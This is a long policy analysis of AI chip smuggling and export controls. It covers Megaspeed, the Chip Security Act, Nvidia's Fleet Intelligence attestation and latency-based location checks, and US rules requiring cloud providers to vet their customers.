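A fairly simple desk check would have raised questions about Megaspeed. Its predecessor was a Chinese company, it had little cash, and one of its main suppliers had links to a blacklisted manufacturer.

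Power capacity is another way to check whether a customer can run the chips it buys. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 136,000 chips in 17,000 servers would need up to about 170 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's largest agreed Malaysian lease, from May 2025, was for 96 megawatts, and a proposed 100-megawatt site was not due until 2026. Smaller sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia might have made up the difference, but a seller could have asked for a list of them. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between the chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its known data centres.

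Ordinary vetting, such as checking company registers, would not have uncovered everything about Megaspeed. The New York Times, citing American intelligence sources, reported in December 2026 that several of its executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency.

Nvidia would have lost close to nothing by refusing Megaspeed from the start, because it had more orders than it could fill for much of 2024 and 2025. Even if nobody else had wanted the chips, it would have lost at most about $3.5 billion in gross profit, which is 75 percent of the $4.6 billion import value. That estimate is too high, because the import value includes the server makers' share. The $3.5 billion, spread over nearly three years, is about 4 percent of what Nvidia now earns in a single quarter.

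Refusing honest customers who look suspicious is the more serious expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 new cloud companies each order $100 million of chips and that five of them are fronts for smugglers. A desk check flags four of the five, along with ten honest companies. Refusing all 14 stops $400 million of smugglers' orders but also loses $1 billion of honest ones. If Nvidia instead spends $100,000 on inspecting each flagged company, the inspections cost $1.4 million, and it can keep the ten honest customers if they pass. It still loses $300 million of gross profit on the smugglers' orders unless it can resell the chips. Careful vetting can't reduce that loss, which gives a seller a reason not to investigate too closely when chips are plentiful.

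### Who could check most cheaply

Aivres dealt directly with the Megaspeed group and knew who was paying, but it was poorly placed to police its customer. Its margins were thin, if they resembled those of other server suppliers, and it had its own links to a blacklisted company. The Commerce Department could combine import data with intelligence, and it spotted Megaspeed first. But criminal investigators are often reluctant to warn a suspect's suppliers, who may keep shipping in the meantime.

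Data-centre landlords are an overlooked source of information about chip customers. They meter electricity, so they can tell every month whether a hall supposedly full of servers is running, without inspecting the servers. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026, seven months before Washington blacklisted Megaspeed. Megaspeed's records list a Bridge lease worth about $122 million, so the removal probably cost Bridge money, although press reports about Megaspeed had by then made keeping it as a tenant risky too.

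However, a landlord can't trace chips that never arrive. Tracing them requires knowing how many chips a customer bought through all its suppliers, and Nvidia is best placed to know this. It already estimates its revenue from indirect customers, and one compliance team could serve the whole supply chain. It would probably be cheapest for Nvidia to count the chips sold for each large customer and ask the landlords how much power that customer uses. Nvidia could have written such a reporting duty into its sales contracts while chips were scarce.

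## The Chip Security Act and the industry's case against it

Nvidia could decide how closely to look at what Megaspeed did with its chips. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may pass as part of the annual defence bill, would remove some of that choice by requiring checks on whether AI chips sold abroad have reached a forbidden country. The industry and its allies object that the checks may not work, and that they would make chips less secure, cost too much, put off foreign buyers and eventually turn into kill switches. The bill's sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, and some of these objections apply much more to the first version than to the latest.

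### What the bill would require

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains the most recent full text of the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan and the act's lead sponsor, proposed it on 28 June as an addition to the defence bill. The text covers export-controlled AI chips that companies design or market for data centres, and computers containing them. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and any chip that stays in the United States. A foundry such as TSMC would have no duties unless it had also designed the chip.

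Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Any of these would count:

- regular inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements by an American-headquartered company, or by another organisation the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
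- signals ("pings") between the chip and a trusted server, which show roughly where the chip is
- any other method that the department thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A company could rely on its own statements only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do that for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. Nvidia could not do it for chips it had sold to a Malaysian cloud company, so those would need inspections or pings. The bill would therefore be less of a burden on the hyperscalers than on Nvidia and its smaller customers.

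The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted location, or when there is evidence of tampering. Suppliers would first get a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. In early March 2026, FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, said the bill makes reporting credible information about diversion mandatory. Letting the department decide whether to require reporting is a real concession, because a supplier with no duty to report can notice a warning and delay telling BIS.

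Another power could do as much about sellers who prefer not to know where their chips are or who uses them. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and could require anyone in the supply chain, from the chip's designer to the guards at the building where it is kept, to provide that information. Under such a rule, Nvidia would have had to answer questions about Megaspeed's chips long before any prosecution.

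If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department would have to give Congress a study of possible mechanisms and their costs by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. It would also have to complete a study of stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering, by the end of 2028 and update it annually for three years. The department could take up to two more years to require what the first study of stronger mechanisms recommended, so stronger controls might not arrive until the end of 2030.

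In return, suppliers might get looser export controls on chips with approved mechanisms, since the first study would have to include any recommendations for relaxing them. Researchers want governments to offer this market access (M), but the bill would only require the department to consider it. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and too many foreign chips were available without such checks.

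### How the bill changed

Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version. As introduced in the House, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on chips. A House redraft that July also accepted inspections and company certifications. By the end of August, the deadline was a year.

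The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which lists no standalone House floor vote on it. That version required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with the department's own recommendations, so the department could limit the requirements by recommending little.

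In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, since nearly every change has helped suppliers, but Rehman offers no direct evidence and admits to having no legal experience. Rehman's other complaint, about the bill's call for "periodic" inspections, is stronger, because a company that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Prosecutors say the smugglers in the Super Micro case had time to fill a warehouse with replicas.

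The sponsors then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported on the move to include it along with two other chip bills in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the defence bill the House had passed with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) suggested that the scandal over Jensen Huang's private life had improved the chances of all three chip bills.

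Senator Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, and neither chamber had voted on it by then. Until the president signs it, no supplier has a duty under the Chip Security Act, and the final wording may differ from Huizenga's June text.

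### Supporters, opponents and money

The bill has support from both parties in Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who rarely agrees with Cotton, wants "any chip that leaves the United States" tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to, Faisal reports. FDD Action endorsed the bill the day before the House committee met.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chip companies, opposed it in a letter that same month. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has also argued against it. Nvidia belongs to the association and has published its own case against kill switches. Nvidia and AMD both lobbied the administration to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions.

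The only public figure for what Nvidia spent on this lobbying is $5 million, which came from Senator Jim Banks and concerned the earlier GAIN AI Act. Lobbying filings can't confirm such a figure because federal law requires companies to report roughly how much they spend on lobbying each quarter and which bills they discuss, but not how much they spend on each bill.

Even if Banks is right, $5 million equals six minutes of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. A law that would cost the company just 0.1 percent of one quarter's revenue, or about $116 million, would be worth spending $5 million to oppose if the spending lowered the chance of passage by a little over four percentage points. Heavy lobbying is therefore weak evidence that a company expects a bill to do it serious harm.

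### Whether the checks are feasible

In its March 2026 letter, the association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Congressman Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying they "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

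Foster sponsors the bill, and the conversations he describes were unrecorded. It isn't clear which version of the bill Nvidia's representatives had in mind. Both statements may be true, since the association speaks for many companies and a small chip designer might struggle with something that Nvidia finds easy. Foster did not ask why Nvidia wasn't using such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

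In May 2025 Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Nvidia's own actions also make it hard for the company to argue that a basic check is impossible. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. Three days earlier, Nvidia had said it would require some foreign customers to use the software.

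Smugglers who expect the check are much harder to catch. They can disconnect a chip so that it cannot respond, and legally held chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers have exported a million chips, that smugglers have taken and disconnected 1,000 of them, and that 1 percent of the rest are offline on a given day. Investigators would have about 11,000 unresponsive chips to explain, only one in 11 of them smuggled. They could narrow the search by looking for whole racks that went offline together, but someone would still have to visit the sites.

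The objection was reasonable against the May 2025 bill, which gave the department six months to require location verification on the chips. It is weak against a version that allows inspections and requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. It is still unclear how many smugglers the checks would catch.

### Back doors, shutdowns and location checks

Nvidia published its main security argument in August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators summoned it over the H20. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* points out that its processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and calls built-in remote controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Secure systems use several layers of protection so one failure does not compromise everything. A kill switch undermines this because anyone who steals the means to operate it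 could disable many machines at once.

This is a strong argument against **remote shutdown**, which lets an outsider stop a chip from working, and against a **secret back door**, a way into a system that the owner doesn't know about and so can't guard or turn off. A **disclosed location check** is less intrusive because the owner knows about it and it only needs to send proof of the chip's identity and rough position. Someone who stole the server's keys might be able to fake or collect locations, but couldn't stop the chip or read the owner's data if the designers kept the location check separate.

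Nvidia compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. A location check is more like letting the dealer find out which country the car is in. Some buyers would dislike that too, but it wouldn't let the dealer stop the car.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new vulnerabilities in American chips and in the allied systems that depend on them. This is partly right, because any added code can contain mistakes, and code in a chip's firmware often has wide access to the rest of the machine. But the danger depends on the design, and many data centres already run monitoring software with similar access. The June text requires the department to prioritise reducing security and confidentiality risks when it considers stronger mechanisms.

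The proposed government record seems a more serious security risk than the pings. A list of where every exported AI chip is and who uses it would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and to smugglers trying to learn which sites officials were watching. The department could reduce the risk by leaving detailed records with suppliers and requesting them only when a check failed.

### What happened to the Clipper chip

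Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency designed mainly for telephones and the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Two people whose telephones contained the chip could scramble their call so that ordinary eavesdroppers heard only noise. But each chip had its own secret key, and the government planned to keep a copy, split in half between two agencies. Under this arrangement, called **key escrow**, investigators with legal authority to tap the line could obtain both halves and decode the call.

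Outside government, using the Clipper chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone wanted it. The government bought most of the Clipper telephones that AT&T made. Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry opposed the plan. People who wanted privacy could download free encryption software such as PGP, for which the government held no keys. Foreign buyers had even less reason to choose a product that let the US government listen in.

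The chip also had a technical flaw. With each call it sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip and recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that the chip protected this block with a checksum, a short code for detecting errors, of only 16 bits, so about one in every 65,536 made-up blocks would pass. A user could try blocks until one passed, then make a strongly encrypted call that investigators couldn't decode. The government had given up on the chip by about 1996.

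Nvidia's statement mentions flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". But Blaze's attack let the chip's own users escape surveillance, and did not let criminals listen to anyone's calls. It is therefore better evidence that smugglers might fake a location check than that hackers would use the check to attack honest owners.

Officials openly announced the Clipper chip's back door, and buyers still refused the chip because it gave the government access to their conversations. Buyers would probably also refuse AI chips that let officials read their models or data, however honestly Nvidia described the feature. A check that revealed only which country a chip was in would give them much less to fear.

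The commercial comparison is weaker, because buyers could replace the Clipper chip with free software, while Nvidia's customers cannot easily switch to another supplier. FDD Action's March summary includes an estimate that American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action has an interest in making American suppliers look hard to replace, but even a much smaller gap would make switching expensive.

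### Foreign trust and the cost of checking

The industry's best-supported objection is that the act would make foreign buyers trust American chips less. China's regulator cited American tracking proposals when it summoned Nvidia. But Chinese buyers now matter less, because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Beijing's complaints about the chip bills also don't show how buyers elsewhere would behave. A cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf may dislike American checks, but it could lose access to American chips altogether if smuggling leads Washington to restrict its country.

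These buyers might object more to the record of end users than to a location signal. A European hospital could accept a server confirming that its chips are in Europe and still not want the US government to hold a list of who uses them. The June text would require the Commerce Department to clarify how its rules apply in countries that restrict data transfers, so the sponsors have evidently heard this complaint. The text does not specify what happens if a foreign law forbids a report that an American rule requires.

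The cost depends mostly on which mechanism the department chooses. At the price Megaspeed paid for its largest racks, one chip and its share of the surrounding equipment cost about $53,000. If an inspection cost $100,000, a figure made up for illustration, each visit would add $10 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $1,000 per chip at a site with 100. Four visits a year would cost the smaller site nearly 8 percent of the purchase price. A software check that cost $150 million to develop would add $150 per chip if spread over a million chips, or about 0.3 percent of the price.

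So inspections could be ruinous for small cloud companies, while pings would be affordable for nearly everyone. But unlike inspections, pings require new code in the chip, which an attacker might exploit. The industry's cost objection therefore applies mainly to inspections, and its security objection to pings.

### Whether a location check leads to a kill switch

The June text says that nothing in it should be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a control that makes a chip work only in permitted places) or physical changes to the chip for location checks. That wording doesn't forbid the department from requiring them. The department would have to study methods for preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and a future administration might argue that a limit on where a chip will run is one of those methods. The chipmakers would have a good case against that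 reading, but they might have to argue it in court.

Foster's own plans give them more reason to worry. In May 2025 he wanted rules that would stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) also proposed licences that expire after a set time. In the November 2026 interview, he promised a new bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Withholding that licence would have much the same effect as remote shutdown.

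A location check would also make the later licensing step easier to build, because both systems need a chip that can prove its identity and a server that the chip contacts regularly. The licence adds an instruction to stop working if the server's reply is missing or unfavourable, which creates the danger to hospitals and airports that Nvidia describes.

Foster would still need a majority in Congress to pass the new bill. For firmer protection, suppliers could ask now for a clause forbidding the department to require remote shutdown. Supporters of location checks would lose nothing by accepting it, unless they hope to add a kill switch later.

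## Nvidia's location checks, from optional to required

While Congress was still working on the Chip Security Act, Nvidia announced a similar requirement. On 30 November 2026 it said neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, free software that identifies a customer's Nvidia chips and helps show where they are. A year earlier Nvidia had presented the same software as an optional way to keep data centres running smoothly.

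### What the software does

A data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains Nvidia chips. The agent reads the chips' temperature, power draw, errors and level of use, and sends these readings (telemetry) to a service that Nvidia runs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can set alerts for when a chip overheats or sits idle. The agent can't change the server's settings. According to Nvidia's notes for programmers, it uses less than 1 percent of the server's processor time.

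Telemetry alone would not convince an inspector, because any computer can send made-up readings. Fleet Intelligence therefore also uses attestation, which Nvidia described when it released the software in May 2026:

1. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a secret key, backed by a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
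4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily, or whenever the operator asks. A pass means that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware produced the measurements, so a replica like those in the Super Micro case could not pass.

Attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Hopper chips made up about three-quarters of the roughly 70,000 chips Megaspeed ordered from Aivres.

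### How reply times limit where a chip can be

Attestation identifies a chip but does not show where it is. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would determine location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based services (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

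Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A message has to reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

| Reply reaches Singapore within | Chip is at most | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
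|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km away | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km away | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km away | Yes |

Cables rarely run straight and routers delay messages, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. A 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a building in Singapore with a poor connection. Nobody can make a chip look much closer than it is, because the signal would have to travel faster than light. A radio link would be faster than fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even then a 3-millisecond reply would put the chip within 450 kilometres.

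The time a chip takes to prepare its answer can also make the location estimate less precise. If signing takes 5 milliseconds and the server can't separate that from travel time, the maximum possible distance grows by 500 kilometres. Nvidia would need servers fairly near its customers and a chip that signs quickly.

The location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, or a third of a millisecond of signal delay, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the checks would easily distinguish Shenzhen from Singapore, but not reliably from Hong Kong, which it borders.

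### What a fast reply leaves open

The timed reply has to come from the chip itself. Suppose a smuggler sends the chips to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer Nvidia's servers. If software on that computer can answer the timed message, the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds and the chips appear to be in Singapore. If the answer needs a fresh signature from the chip, the computer has to forward the message to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 milliseconds. To fake the location, the smuggler would then have to extract each chip's secret key, the kind of chip-by-chip expense Rohlf thinks a governance mechanism should impose.

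It isn't clear which design Nvidia uses. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains attestation results and telemetry but has no instructions for a timed check. Customers themselves assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country, and can then download an inventory of their machines. An inspector who relied on those zone labels would be taking the customer's word for where the machines are.

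A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Alibaba's subsidiary rented computing from Megaspeed, and if all the rented chips had stayed in Malaysia, they would have passed the check.

Smugglers can also disconnect the chips. While the software was optional, a missing signal meant little because many owners had never installed it. Once a neocloud has to run it, a rack that never reports is a reason to investigate. But someone has to know that the rack should be reporting, so Nvidia would have to track which neoclouds receive the chips it sells to server makers.

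### From a dashboard to a condition of sale

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, while still developing it. It called the software an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and promised it would help operators control energy use and find failing parts early. The announcement did not mention smuggling. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that making the software optional might limit its effect on smugglers, who could choose not to install it.

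Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, had tried it early, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its warnings of failures. Such benefits are the customer value (V) in the supplier's calculation, and Nvidia evidently found enough of it to fund the engineering before requiring anyone to use the software.

By early November 2026, computing providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* attributes this to Bloomberg. Providers could still decline the software by giving up partner status. The 30 November requirement applies to non-US neoclouds in general, though Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

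Nvidia said that day that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Megaspeed alone had imported about 136,000.

The chip shortage gives Nvidia considerable power to impose such conditions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must also list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the report. Such lists would cover part of what a location check misses, but they are also commercially useful to Nvidia because they show which neoclouds have real demand.

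### The rest of the November programme

Nvidia announced several other measures on 30 November. A new chief compliance officer, whom it had not yet hired, will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang, so employees will be able to raise doubts about a customer without going through him. The chief security officer and a new vice-president for global intelligence will report only to Huang.

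The vice-president will lead a national-security team that includes former government staff. The team will assess the risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Inspectors can find things that software can't, such as a room full of unplugged servers, if the host lets them into the room.

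The company also said it was applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide and would support a law to give them a firmer legal basis. It said it trusted Congress to decide which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied against Congress's attempt to put American buyers first.

### Why Nvidia changed course

Customers' wish to manage their chips explains why the software exists, but not why Nvidia made it compulsory, since a neocloud that wants a dashboard will install one without being required to. It also doesn't explain why the requirement leaves out American companies, which have the same need to monitor their chips for overheating.

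The investigations are a more convincing reason. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia made its announcement the day before Huang was due to face Congress. It also cites Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The requirement applies to the kind of customer Megaspeed was, and because critics accuse Nvidia of deliberate blindness, the company has an obvious use for a tool that checks where its chips are.

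Export licences gave Nvidia another reason. Since 19 November, the remote-access rules have required suppliers to have a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A week later, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop deliveries to all of these countries except Brazil. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) connects the halt to the licence requirement. Buyers in the four countries had lost their supply, at least for a time, and proof of location might help them get it back.

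Richard Rudometkin is vice-president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a regional office in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new American rules were "time consuming" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would win approval for his customers, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

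Rudometkin complained about the licensing process but had no objection to the software itself, as one would expect if market access (M) is large and the check costs little. But he is only one reseller, and he sells servers rather than renting them out. A neocloud might worry more about the telemetry, which shows how busy its chips are. Nvidia decides how many chips each neocloud gets and has promised to rent spare capacity from some, so it would benefit from knowing which are struggling. Nvidia has described the data as "customer managed", and there is no public evidence that it uses the readings this way.

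Licences can't easily explain the whole change, because the report about partner status appeared ten days before the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rules. Nvidia may have known the rules were coming, but the Megaspeed investigation had already been running for two years.

The Chip Security Act probably mattered too. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms satisfy the law, and software already running on 100,000 chips would be a natural candidate. Nvidia has always opposed mechanisms that can switch chips off, and would much rather have officials approve its own read-only tool.

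The investigations therefore seem the most likely trigger for the change, and licences the main reason for neoclouds to accept it. Nvidia had a finished product from May 2026 but left it optional for most of the next six months, although smuggling was already publicly known. It made the product mandatory when the expected penalties (P) and the threat to market access had both risen sharply.

### Why American clouds are outside the requirement

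There is a reasonable case for starting with foreign neoclouds, because export controls concern chips that leave the country and many neoclouds are young companies with little history to check. Hyperscalers usually run their own buildings and already keep an inventory of what is in them. The Chip Security Act would also be less strict with hyperscalers.

Nvidia also has less power over its largest customers. Hyperscalers account for more than half of its data-centre revenue, and several of them design competing chips. They would probably resist reporting to Nvidia every day on how they use its products, whereas a small neocloud in Malaysia that needs Nvidia's chips can hardly refuse.

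But a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where its chips are. The requirement appears to exempt an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia, yet it covers a Norwegian one whose chips never leave Norway. A smuggler could respond by setting up an American shell company, or by posing as a manufacturer or university that wants chips for its own use. Requiring the software on all chips located abroad, whoever owns them, would close most of this gap. Hyperscalers would need to do little engineering to comply, though they might still object to sharing the data.

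### Who checks Nvidia

Nvidia makes the chips, issues the certificates, records the correct firmware values and runs the service that determines whether a chip passes. It also sells to the customers whose chips it checks, which gives it some reason not to make the test too strict.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so outsiders can see what the program collects, but not how Nvidia's servers judge the evidence. An outside attestation service doesn't necessarily help. Intel offers one that can examine a server's processor and its Nvidia chip together, but Intel checks only the processor's evidence and sends the Nvidia chip's evidence to Nvidia.

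The Commerce Department, or a company it trusts, could make the checks more independent of Nvidia by running its own timing servers in Singapore and elsewhere and checking the chips' signatures using Nvidia's certificates and reference values. Nvidia would still have to be honest about the certificates, but it would no longer decide alone which chips had passed.

Who receives the results matters as much. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips for audits by BIS, so BIS may learn of a failure only when an auditor asks, unless the Chip Security Act becomes law and BIS uses the power it would gain to require reports.

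Separately, Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord would improve the location checks only if those standards, or the auditors' contracts, cover export compliance.

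### What AMD, Intel and Google offer

AMD is the rival best placed to gain if neoclouds dislike Nvidia's requirement, because it sells accelerators to the same kinds of customer and does not appear to have announced a similar requirement. But its advantage is probably small, unlike that of the exempt rivals that took so much business from the hypothetical designer in the supplier's calculation. A buyer in Malaysia needs an American licence for AMD's advanced chips too, so switching would mean giving up Nvidia's software and still dealing with the same officials, with less evidence to offer them.

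Intel's attestation service verifies that a server's processor is genuine and in the expected state, but it doesn't verify the processor's location. Intel could in principle add timed replies to check location, but it sells few AI accelerators, so it has less to gain from reassuring export officials.

Google tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres for security, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). If Google placed large numbers of these chips in other companies' data centres, it would face the problem Nvidia has now, and would have to decide whether to require a location check in its first contracts or only after a scandal.

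## Rules that make cloud providers identify their customers

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that a Chinese company is renting it. The cloud provider can find that out most easily, because it signs the contract and collects the rent. American officials have tried twice to make providers identify their customers. The first attempt, in 2024, would have applied to American cloud companies, and their trade groups objected. The second, in force since 19 November 2026, places the greatest burden on their competitors in Southeast Asia.

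### From a narrow proposal to a broad draft

Egan and Heim proposed a deliberately narrow scheme in 2023. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only customers who could train the most advanced models, and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would verify who those customers were, keep records and report the risky ones, while everyone else could still open an account with a credit card.

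Microsoft publicly supported customer vetting in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023. It proposed applying banking's know-your-customer principle to the most powerful AI models, which it also wanted the government to license. These rules would probably be a small burden for Microsoft, because it already signs contracts with most of its large customers and can support a compliance department more easily than a small rival can.

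The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 covered far more customers. It grew out of a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to collect the name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses of every foreign customer, even one on a free trial, and establish who really owned the account. Because of a later executive order on AI, providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

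Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has a million foreign accounts and each identity check costs $5. Checking every account would cost $5 million, mostly spent on people who rent a small web server. Investigating only its 100 largest AI customers, at $10,000 each, would cost $1 million and tell the provider much more about the customers who could train a powerful model.

Trade groups for cloud and software companies objected to the cost and the risk to privacy. They also doubted that the checks would stop a hacker with a stolen identity, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. That warning was self-interested but reasonable, because the draft applied only to American providers and a customer who disliked the questions could switch to a foreign one.

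The department does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on model training but not for the identity checks.

American cloud companies also disliked the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued that month. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide and limited how much of their computing power American clouds could place in most countries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that the limits would drive customers in friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in the same document that introduced the November 2026 controls.

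### A rule about chips that governs rentals

The government could not simply apply its chip controls to cloud computing. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore generally rent the same chip in Johor, Malaysia.

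The new rule avoids this by regulating the chip. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or to move it between or within foreign countries, if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese under this test.

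The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a Malaysian neocloud buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use. This puts most of the risk on the neocloud, which bills the customer directly, whereas Nvidia may not know who will rent a chip two years after it ships.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Officials will decide licence applications case by case.

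Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat to market access (M) probably matters more here than a fine (P). A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets, but losing access to the next generation of chips could put a neocloud out of business wherever it is based.

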